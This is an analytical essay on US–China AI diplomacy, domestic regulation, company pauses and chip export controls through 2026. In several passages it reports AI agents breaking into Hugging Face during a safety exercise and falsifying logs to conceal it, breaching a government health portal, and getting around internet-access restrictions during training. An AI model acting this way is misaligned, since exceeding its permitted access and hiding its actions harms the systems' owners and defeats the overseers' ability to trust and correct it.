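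*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) makes a more modest case for the method, since it doesn't primarily aim to show that models behave like people or states. One attraction is that researchers can read the reasoning that models keep private from one another, which historians can't do for Stalin or Nixon. Researchers could also look for gaps in a proposed treaty, for example by asking models to find ways to cheat, and then check the results with human players.

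The experiments would matter more directly if governments relied on such models for advice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* argues that no arms control agreement could then realistically be enforced, since nobody can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. This goes too far, because nobody could verify what Soviet leaders would decide in a crisis either, and arms control relied on inspectors counting missiles instead. But two governments that relied on models biased towards escalation would probably find it harder to negotiate and to stay calm after a false alarm.

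### Public opinion

The American and Chinese publics appear to agree that AI needs rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries on how strongly they agreed or disagreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, "that AI requires regulation". On average, Chinese, British and American respondents agreed most strongly. Germans and Brazilians agreed a little less, and Indians and South Africans agreed least, although most of the scale's range still lay below their average. People who saw AI as a high risk, or who knew more about it, were more supportive. Trust in technology companies made no significant difference.

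This is evidence against the idea that people in the two leading AI countries oppose regulation because they want to win. But it is weak evidence about an international agreement, because the question doesn't mention China, the United States or the speed of development. An American who strongly agrees that AI requires regulation could be thinking of rules on privacy or deepfakes, and still want the United States to build superintelligence first. Chinese respondents may have been thinking of their government's existing rules, and some may have been reluctant to criticize official policy.

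To find out whether a race narrative lowers support for restraint, researchers would have to randomly assign some respondents to read that the United States and China are in a contest that one of them will win, and others to read about the same technology without the contest. Both groups would answer separate questions about their country slowing AI alone and slowing it jointly with the other country, because a single question about "slowing AI" would not distinguish between the two.

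*Governing Artificial Intelligence* also includes a conjoint experiment, which measures how each feature of a proposal affects support for it. The same method could test the even-costs argument by asking Americans about treaties that differ in how far ahead the United States is, how much each country gives up, and whether inspectors could catch cheating. If Americans objected to uneven costs only when inspections were weak, for instance, their apparent demand for fairness might be mostly fear of being cheated.

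Even with strong public support for an agreement, either government might refuse to sign. Voters helped push the United States into the 1922 naval treaty, but a minority of senators could block an AI treaty that most Americans wanted. China's leaders worry about public discontent, but they do not face competitive national elections. Opinion surveys are therefore more useful for judging the political risk of an agreement to American politicians than for predicting whether Beijing would accept it.

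## US–China talks on AI from 2023 to 2026

Between November 2023 and early December 2026, the United States and China reached several small agreements on AI. These are better evidence of what the two governments will accept than games or surveys are. The governments agreed to talk, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Neither agreed to train fewer or weaker models, or to admit inspectors.

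| Meeting | What the governments agreed | Cost to each side | Limit on capability | Could the other side check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Frontier AI could do serious harm and calls for cooperation | Almost none | None | Nothing definite to check |
| California, November 2023 | To hold government talks on AI | Officials' time | None | Yes, because both would attend |
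| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing beyond an exchange of views | Officials' time | None | Nothing to check |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | None for the United States, probably little for China | None, only on one use | No |
| Busan, October 2025 | Nothing on AI | None | None | Nothing to check |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold a new government dialogue | Officials' time | None | Yes, because both would attend |
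| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Some secrecy and embarrassment | None | Only in part |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | On the American account, human involvement in military decisions, and "joint guardrails" | Depends on what the words mean | None, only on military use | No |

### From Bletchley to Lima

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to work together to understand the danger but did not agree to any limits on AI.

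Two weeks later, Presidents Biden and Xi met south of San Francisco and agreed to establish government talks on AI. Xinhua, China's state news agency, announced the agreement in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post had predicted that they would go further and pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads.

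The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) reports that both sides called them constructive. But American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on China's technology industry. The two governments issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

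The two governments also wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Beijing saw them mainly as a way to stabilize the overall relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington saw them as a specialist channel for managing security risks. A meeting can still serve Beijing's purpose without settling anything, so China's willingness to keep talking is weak evidence that it would accept limits on AI.

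In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. The pledge required no change in US policy, because the United States had already committed to keeping a human in the loop in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. China had said less about its own arrangements, but there is no public sign that it planned to automate the decision. Neither country can check the other's command systems. The pledge also does not rule out AI that detects an attack and recommends a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide might depend heavily on that advice.

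Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in mid-2026, calls the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by then. It also reports that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of American administration in January 2025. It attributes this mainly to staffing, because generalist diplomats and National Security Council officials had run the American side instead of agencies that could test models and had authority over them. Staffing is probably only part of the reason. President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office, so he might well have dropped a better-staffed channel too.

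### Busan and Beijing

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, mainly to settle a trade dispute. They lowered average American tariffs on Chinese goods from 57% to 47% and extended a truce on steeper increases, according to Fortune (2025). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists what China promised in return, including ending its export controls on rare earths and halting shipments of the chemicals used to make fentanyl. The presidents discussed chip sales but reached no agreement on AI safety. The Chinese account mentioned AI only as one of the fields in which the two countries could cooperate.

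The next agreement came from Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and at least $17 billion a year of farm exports, but does not mention AI.

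Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of an AI safety protocol during the visit, so the omission does not mean that China invented an agreement. Asia Society treats Washington's silence as an early sign that US institutions were less ready for the talks. The silence may also have been political, since an administration that had promised to win the AI race had little reason to publicize talks with China.

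### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

AI came up again in trade talks on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent concentrated on a channel for reporting AI incidents, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports. When the visit ended on 25 September, both governments announced the result in nearly the same words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which differ as follows:

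| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence," not only systems that far exceed humans, so the American title makes the talks sound more ambitious than they are. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said more cautiously that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording. The Chinese text used "AI" throughout.

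Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected a warning whenever an autonomous AI agent gained unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold might require a government to report many break-ins that did little damage, most of which it could leave unreported under Chan's.

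Triolo added that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then need technical staff to run the channel. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A quick warning could help most after an accident, because the affected country might otherwise mistake the accident for an attack, whereas a government that had planned an attack would be unlikely to give warning of it.

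The channel would not slow either country's AI development, but a government that reported through it would have to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a system, and might reveal a weakness in its networks. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protected such information. Coe and Vaynman find a more serious form of this problem in arms inspections, where a government learns more about its rival than whether the rival is complying.

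The agreement may also burden the two countries less equally than its wording suggests. The best-known incidents of 2026 involved American systems, so the United States might have more to report. Either government could break the agreement by not reporting an incident, and the other would find out only if it detected the incident itself. Either government could also refuse to answer when the other called. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had a line for that purpose.

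Trump did not present the talks as a way to restrain AI. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the summit he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too. During the visit, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Trump then told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, and that it would stay ahead. He also said that he and Xi had not spent much time on the subject. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan covered the talks in *Washington and Beijing Cooperate to Address AI Incidents*.

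Trump's two descriptions of China's position are hard to reconcile. If Xi did ask for a halt, it would be the only known case in these talks of one president asking the other for restraint that required sacrifice, and the United States would have refused because it was ahead, as the even-costs argument predicts. But Trump's remark is weak evidence of what Xi asked for, and better evidence that Trump thinks a halt would mainly benefit China.

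### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Officials had expected the next step at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the presidents' meeting there would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. That would have gone further than anything since 2023, because each government would have had to show the other something about how it judges whether models have dangerous abilities.

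Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters reports three versions of it from the same interview:

- Humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.
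- Neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

A rule about any military decision would cover a drone that chooses its own target. A rule about launching major operations would allow that drone if a person had ordered the operation. The United States probably has something close to the second, narrower rule in mind, which would not require it to give up anything. Pentagon policy already calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and on 30 September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*.

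The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not confirm any of the three. In it, Xi urges the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention military decisions. Xi had used similar words in Washington in September, so they are not new. Xinhua does report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship.

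Trump gave a different account at a press conference on 20 November, saying that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The White House did not respond to a request for more comment before Frudd's article appeared. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites an American broadcaster rather than a Chinese official for Trump's remarks about safeguards.

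Most likely, the presidents agreed on a general principle in conversation and American officials later described it in more definite terms. China may instead have accepted a specific commitment and chosen not to publicize it. In either case, the Lima statement is firmer because both governments published it. The leaders could issue a joint text when they wanted to. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that on the day they met, Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin released a declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

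It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November, as both governments had promised. Xinhua's account and the American reports of the summit do not mention a session, although officials may have held one without announcing it. On the day of the presidents' meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the two sides still had to settle the details of the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

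### International summits and the United Nations

The two countries have also had chances to sign the same non-binding declarations at larger meetings. They have often made different choices:

| Meeting | Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| The Hague, February 2023 | Military AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Military AI | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
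| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Military AI | Did not sign | Did not sign |

About 60 countries signed the declaration in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the principles on military AI. None of these texts set limits or created inspections, so the refusals had little to do with how burdensome restraint would have been. The American position changed with the administration, from signing at Bletchley under Biden to refusing in Paris under Trump. China refused to sign in Seoul when the United States was willing to.

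A similar change took place at the United Nations. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use AI, and each country co-sponsored the other's. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. When the Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against it.

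China says it wants the UN to play the central role, and it has proposed a world AI cooperation organization headquartered in Shanghai. Even so, Guo called the talks with Washington an "important pathway" for governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Beijing gives up little by supporting both, and a UN process in which most members are developing countries might suit it better than a US-led one.

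Trump has instead moved towards a bilateral deal with China. ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports him saying at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A day later he announced the joint guardrails with Xi. The two statements are compatible if he objects mainly to rules that other countries write. After the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though he ruled out any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

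### What the record means for the two arguments

The United States and China made commitments while competing hard. This contradicts the strongest version of the argument that racing hinders agreement, namely that rivals in a race will agree on nothing. Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States signed a declaration with nine partner countries on protecting sensitive technologies. The next day it tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The presidents still met, and at the press conference where he announced the joint guardrails, Trump also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

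A more careful version of the claim, that racing prevents restraint that requires sacrifice, fits the record much better, since there has been no such restraint. But the record is weak evidence even for this version. Apart from Trump's remark about what China wanted, there is no public sign that either government has offered the other a cap on training or a pause, so nobody knows how the other would have responded. Each government might also have reasons besides the race not to make such an offer. Many of the methods for verifying a cap are unfinished, and a government that thinks the danger is small would not want to slow down even without a rival.

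The talks also give little support to the even-costs argument. The costs of these agreements were fairly even, but only because they were close to zero, which would be true however large the gap between the two countries. The timing of the talks has no obvious link to the gap. The American lead stayed at several months while the two governments began talks, let them lapse for two years and started again. Bessent claimed that the American lead made an agreement possible, but the United States was also ahead in 2025, when there were no talks.

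After Shenzhen, Bessent was asked how the United States could cooperate on military AI while trying to win the AI race. He said that the two questions were "very different", and that requiring a human in major operations had nothing to do with competition. That is mostly right in 2026, because such a rule does not slow the training of AI models. But this could change if AI systems come to plan and fight much faster than people can follow, because the side that waits for a human decision could then be at a serious disadvantage. Each side would be relying on the other to follow the rule, without being able to check that it did.

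Small agreements might still lead to larger ones. Sisson told VOA that even a modest result could give the two countries something to build on. People usually compare this to the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They banned nuclear tests above ground in the same year, but did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and the hotline probably contributed little to either treaty. If AI develops as quickly as many researchers expect, the United States and China may not have nine years to get from a small agreement to a larger one.

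### Other reasons for the talks

The AI incidents of summer 2026 are one plausible reason for the talks. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Three weeks before the Washington summit, Xiao Qian, who studies international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cited the growing number of incidents as a reason for talks in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

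The incidents don't explain why the talks resumed, because Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue in May and the Hugging Face attack was in July. They may explain the content of the September agreement, since the channel is for this kind of event. Bessent said that the dialogue could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents, as well as cyber and biological weapons held by non-state groups. The systems known to be responsible for the incidents were American, so China also had a new reason to want a warning. In November, Bessent said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, which is hard to reconcile with these incidents.

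The incidents may also have changed Trump's mind. In September he wanted to leave AI where it was, but by 20 November he was worried that it "may be too super". KJZZ links the timing to a run of technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and reports that voters from both parties had opposed the unchecked growth of data centers in the midterm elections. Trump's tone changed even though the capability gap had not closed in those two months. This fits the models in which restraint depends more on how much a government fears disaster than on how close its rival is, though a president can change his tone without changing policy.

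Trade better explains why the talks exist. Asia Society reports that the AI dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations. Trump had put Treasury Secretary Bessent in charge of those negotiations, which helps explain why the Treasury leads the dialogue. The September agreement on AI was one item in an eight-point package that also included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. Including AI in such a package makes sense for Beijing, which sees AI talks partly as a way to steady the relationship. But it also makes the talks fragile, because a new tariff fight could end them even if nothing had changed in AI. The governments have extended their trade truce by two months, from 10 November 2026 to about 10 January 2027.

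Leaders' own preferences can also help or hinder agreement. Trump's administration let the Geneva channel lapse, and Trump then agreed to a new one. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told the Global Times, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), that the Republican losses in the midterms had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, thought the United States wanted to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. If he is right, the United States will readily sign any agreement that leaves its lead intact, as every agreement so far has done.

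Even if both presidents wanted a more demanding agreement, they would need officials who could carry it out. Asia Society argues that in both countries, the people who know how to test models are not the ones with power. In the United States, CAISI has the most expertise in testing frontier models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. China has no body with clear responsibility for judging the risks of such models. Asia Society expects the two governments to need at least a year or two to set up a layered set of technical exchanges and narrow safety measures, and it does not expect a single treaty.

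It suggests that the two countries begin with the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and similar weapons, because neither wants others to gain those abilities. The U.S. Department of Energy's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for such risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, so at least the American side has some expertise. Cybersecurity would be harder, since each country suspects the other of attacking its networks. Some Chinese experts would also start small. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and proposes exchanges on testing, as well as joint exercises in which officials practice responding to an AI accident.

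## How competition has shaped safety rules and chip controls

Safety rules and export controls can delay companies' work and cost them money, so they are a better test of competition's effect than the summits have been. American leaders have often cited China as a reason to reject rules, but some companies have slowed down and some states have passed laws anyway. The federal government has loosened and tightened its chip controls several times, apparently without asking China to restrain its AI development in any way.

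### China as a reason to avoid rules

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many examples of the argument that the United States cannot afford to regulate AI during a race. When President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, the White House called the order's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. That May, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without burdening developers with European-style rules. The House of Representatives voted that month to ban state AI regulation for ten years, and supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

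The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was milder than its title, "Winning the Race", suggests. It told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, and to limit funding where those rules might hinder its use. But it also called for CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, and for research into how to understand and control AI systems. Such testing and research barely slow development, so a government can support them and still put speed first.

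Trump's statements have varied. In September 2026, while some technology executives were calling for slower development, he phoned Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails': Trump warns US must win AI race* quotes him as saying that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He added that critics of AI were helping people who did not want it to succeed, possibly including China.

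Two months later, days after heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections, Trump told the columnist Ross Douthat in a *60 Minutes* interview that he did not mind guardrails and was willing to work with Democrats on them (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of Ross Douthat's interview with President Trump*, 2026). But he said he would not accept rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, as The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reported. He also said that China had no guardrails.

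China does have some AI rules. Abiri describes its 2023 rules on generative AI, which require companies to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and follow "core socialist values". Competition may have softened them, since an earlier draft would have required every company to get a license first. But the final rules mostly govern what AI may say, so Trump would have been more accurate if he had said that China does little to limit how powerful its models become.

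Douthat also pointed out that some industry leaders put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10%. Lautier reports in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that Trump replied that China would have the technology anyway, and that the risk was less real than people said and could be managed. Verified Chinese restraint would answer only the first of these reasons to keep going. A president who believes the danger is small would have little reason to slow down even without competition from China.

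Chinese officials also resist limits. At the Bletchley Park summit, the Chinese delegate Wu Zhaohui said that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI. Abiri reads a Chinese position paper from the same period as rejecting any enforceable ceiling. That reading may go too far, because the paper warns against frameworks that would contain China's progress. A ceiling that applied equally to China and the United States might be more acceptable, although Beijing could still object that it would leave the United States ahead.

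### The Regulation Sacrifice

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief behind these statements the Regulation Sacrifice. It holds that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any safety rule could, so a government should win first and regulate later. Abiri argues that this would fail even on its own terms, because it depends on three doubtful assumptions:

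- A burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow companies down enough to affect the race.
- Being first brings more security than the new dangers take away.

Abiri argues that a lead in AI will not last, pointing first to test scores. On one popular ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, and its companies attracted $109 billion in private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. Abiri attributes the narrowing to cheaper computing, openly released models, and researchers who take their knowledge from one employer to another.

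These figures overstate how much of the lead disappeared, as percentages do on any test that strong models nearly ace. Measured in months, American companies' lead has been short, but they have kept it by continually renewing it. Falling costs also help the leader, which can spend the savings on a larger model. Abiri's evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that no single burst of speed will settle the contest.

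Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by making their legal liability more predictable, and cites research on environmental regulation that has generally found small effects on competitiveness. The comparison with environmental regulation is reasonable for a duty to test models or report accidents, but not for a pause, which is meant to slow companies down. The argument is therefore strong against politicians who refuse inexpensive rules because of China, but much weaker as a case that costly restraint would be safe.

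Abiri objects to the last assumption, arguing that rushed AI endangers the country that builds it. The article's examples include cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, biological weapons that are easier to make, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Because AI spreads quickly, rivals also soon acquire any dangerous abilities the leader creates. This rapid spread also limits what domestic rules can achieve, because if American companies declined to build a dangerous system, Chinese developers might build one some months later. If Abiri is right about how fast AI spreads, national rules can delay some dangers, but preventing them would require an agreement with China.

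Abiri also blames the race for the weakness of existing international agreements. The Bletchley declaration's only firm commitment was to meet again, and the G7 group of wealthy democracies made its reports on AI risks voluntary. Competition probably contributed, but governments also weaken agreements for other reasons. For example, the Paris climate targets are voluntary largely because of the US Senate, rather than any race between governments.

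### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A politician or company can cite competition with China to justify a decision they would have made anyway. One way to test this is to check whether their other decisions fit with wanting to beat China.

The H200 sales already fit poorly with a policy of beating China above all else. The race also makes it hard to explain opposition to rules that demand very little of companies. California's law on frontier AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, mainly requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Writing a report does not make a company lose its lead over China. But, as Lautier describes, Trump signed an executive order that December telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking his adviser David Sacks to prepare a single federal law to replace them.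 The administration may have worried more about fifty different sets of rules than about any one of them. A single federal law with the same duties as California's would solve that problem, so Congress's treatment of such a law would be a better test of whether the race explains the opposition.

The companies have their own interests. OpenAI told the government in March 2025 that China's Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and that state rules could undermine national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Abiri compares this with Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Facebook would have had reason to oppose a breakup even without Chinese competitors. The executives may still have believed their warnings, since people easily believe in dangers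 that support what they already want.

California legislators passed a law despite these warnings, and New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both laws require disclosure and neither limits how capable a model may be, so they show only that the race narrative cannot stop inexpensive rules. Newsom had vetoed a more demanding California bill in 2024, but his main objection had little to do with China. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how dangerous their uses were.

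### Companies that slowed down

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous models. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This applies the lead-first argument to a company, which will be cautious if its lead is large enough.

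OpenAI and Google were more likely than any Chinese company to deny Anthropic a significant lead, because the best Chinese models were several months behind. An agreement between the United States and China would not restore the old promise unless it also restrained the American companies. Officials who describe AI as a race between two countries leave out these companies' constant competition for customers, investors and researchers.

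Even so, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work later that year:

- On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.
- On 31 August Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
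- In September OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and use of software tools for its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks, according to The Wall Street Journal.

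These decisions contradict the claim that no company can slow down while its rivals continue. Neither company waited for the other, or for China, to pause. But the pauses followed failures of the companies' own systems, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A company that cannot control its models risks lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, so a short pause may have been the best commercial choice. Stopping because a future model might endanger everyone is harder, since the company would bear all the cost and receive only a small part of the benefit.

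The August pause also lasted only two weeks, about a thirteenth of a six-month lead, so OpenAI was in little danger of falling behind China. It was more likely to fall behind its American competitors, which were much closer.

Dario Amodei proposed something more deliberate in September 2026, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He recommended three steps:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them.
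2. The industry coordinates how fast it advances.
3. Governments cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the first step, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, and Elon Musk supported the essay. According to Abiri, this was a considerable change for Amodei, who had told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries.

The essay's proposal initially requires nothing from China. American companies can admit evaluators and slow down together while Chinese companies carry on, as long as they do not slow by more than their lead. A longer slowdown would require an agreement under which Chinese companies slow down too. A lead of four to nine months would allow a useful delay before releasing a dangerous model, but it is far too short for the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has suggested.

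Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to hold back production, so AI companies might need the government's permission to slow down together. Trump's remarks about a hoax, made the same month, suggest permission would have been hard to get then. His greater openness after the midterms may have improved the chances.

### How the United States has used chip controls

The United States began restricting sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed slower chips to satisfy the rules, and the government tightened the rules a year later. The H20 was Nvidia's response to the tighter version. The main decisions since then are these:

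| Date | US decision | Known scale | What the United States received |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Required licenses to sell the H20 to China, in effect stopping sales | Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in one quarter | Nothing |
| July–August 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | No public total | 15% of the revenue, and Chinese rare-earth magnets as part of a trade deal |
| December 2025 | Announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 | Rules issued in January 2026 capped sales at half the volume sold to US customers | A 25% fee |
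| November 2026 | Required licenses for chips in foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies | Applies above the power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips | Nothing |

Chinese companies may not buy chips even when the United States allows their sale. After the United States allowed H20 sales again, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip, citing security concerns. In August 2026, Nvidia assumed no data-center revenue from China in its sales forecast for the next quarter, although the United States had approved H200 sales months earlier.

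Chinese companies had also been renting American chips in other countries, which the existing controls on shipments to China did not prevent. The November 2026 rule addressed this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license if a data center anywhere in the world will give such a company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also apply to chips already installed, if a data center starts using them for a restricted customer. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of 750 chips and reports that data centers already serving these customers have 90 days to get a license.

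Suppliers also need licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though chips for American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt.

The Commerce Department said it wanted to stop companies from evading the existing controls, but a scandal seems to have influenced the timing of the rule. Days earlier, Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China (Associated Press, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal called the rule the latest sign of the scandal's influence on policy (quoted in Political Wire, *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports*, 2026). *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the department was rushing to appear tough after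 reports that it had ignored smuggling.

Officials had also been fighting among themselves. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) relays a CNN report that Treasury Secretary Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier that month. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* reports that Trump defended Lutnick. He also said he understood both sides and that relations with China were good. The Commerce Department issued the rule, which states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it. A scandal and a dispute between departments explain this decision at least as well as any strategy for winning the race.

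### Controls as a way to afford restraint

One argument for chip controls is that a chip shortage in China helps American companies keep a lead, which gives them more time to be careful. Amodei's reasoning and Anthropic's policy of pausing only when it has a significant lead both imply this.

Chinese developers have rented American chips in Malaysia, which they would have had little reason to do if they had enough of their own. This is good evidence that the chip shortage hurts them. It is less clear that the controls have lengthened the American lead in models, which has stayed within a few months of its average since 2023. The gap might have closed without the controls, or it might have stayed the same because Chinese companies could still rent chips and learn from American models. In Gan's model, chip controls alone would gain the leader only a little time.

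Chip controls also depend on other countries. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) notes that Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan have to accept losses for their companies in China. Trump's trade policy had given them reason to reconsider. The November 2026 rule requires similar help from data centers in Southeast Asia, where governments want good relations with both the United States and China.

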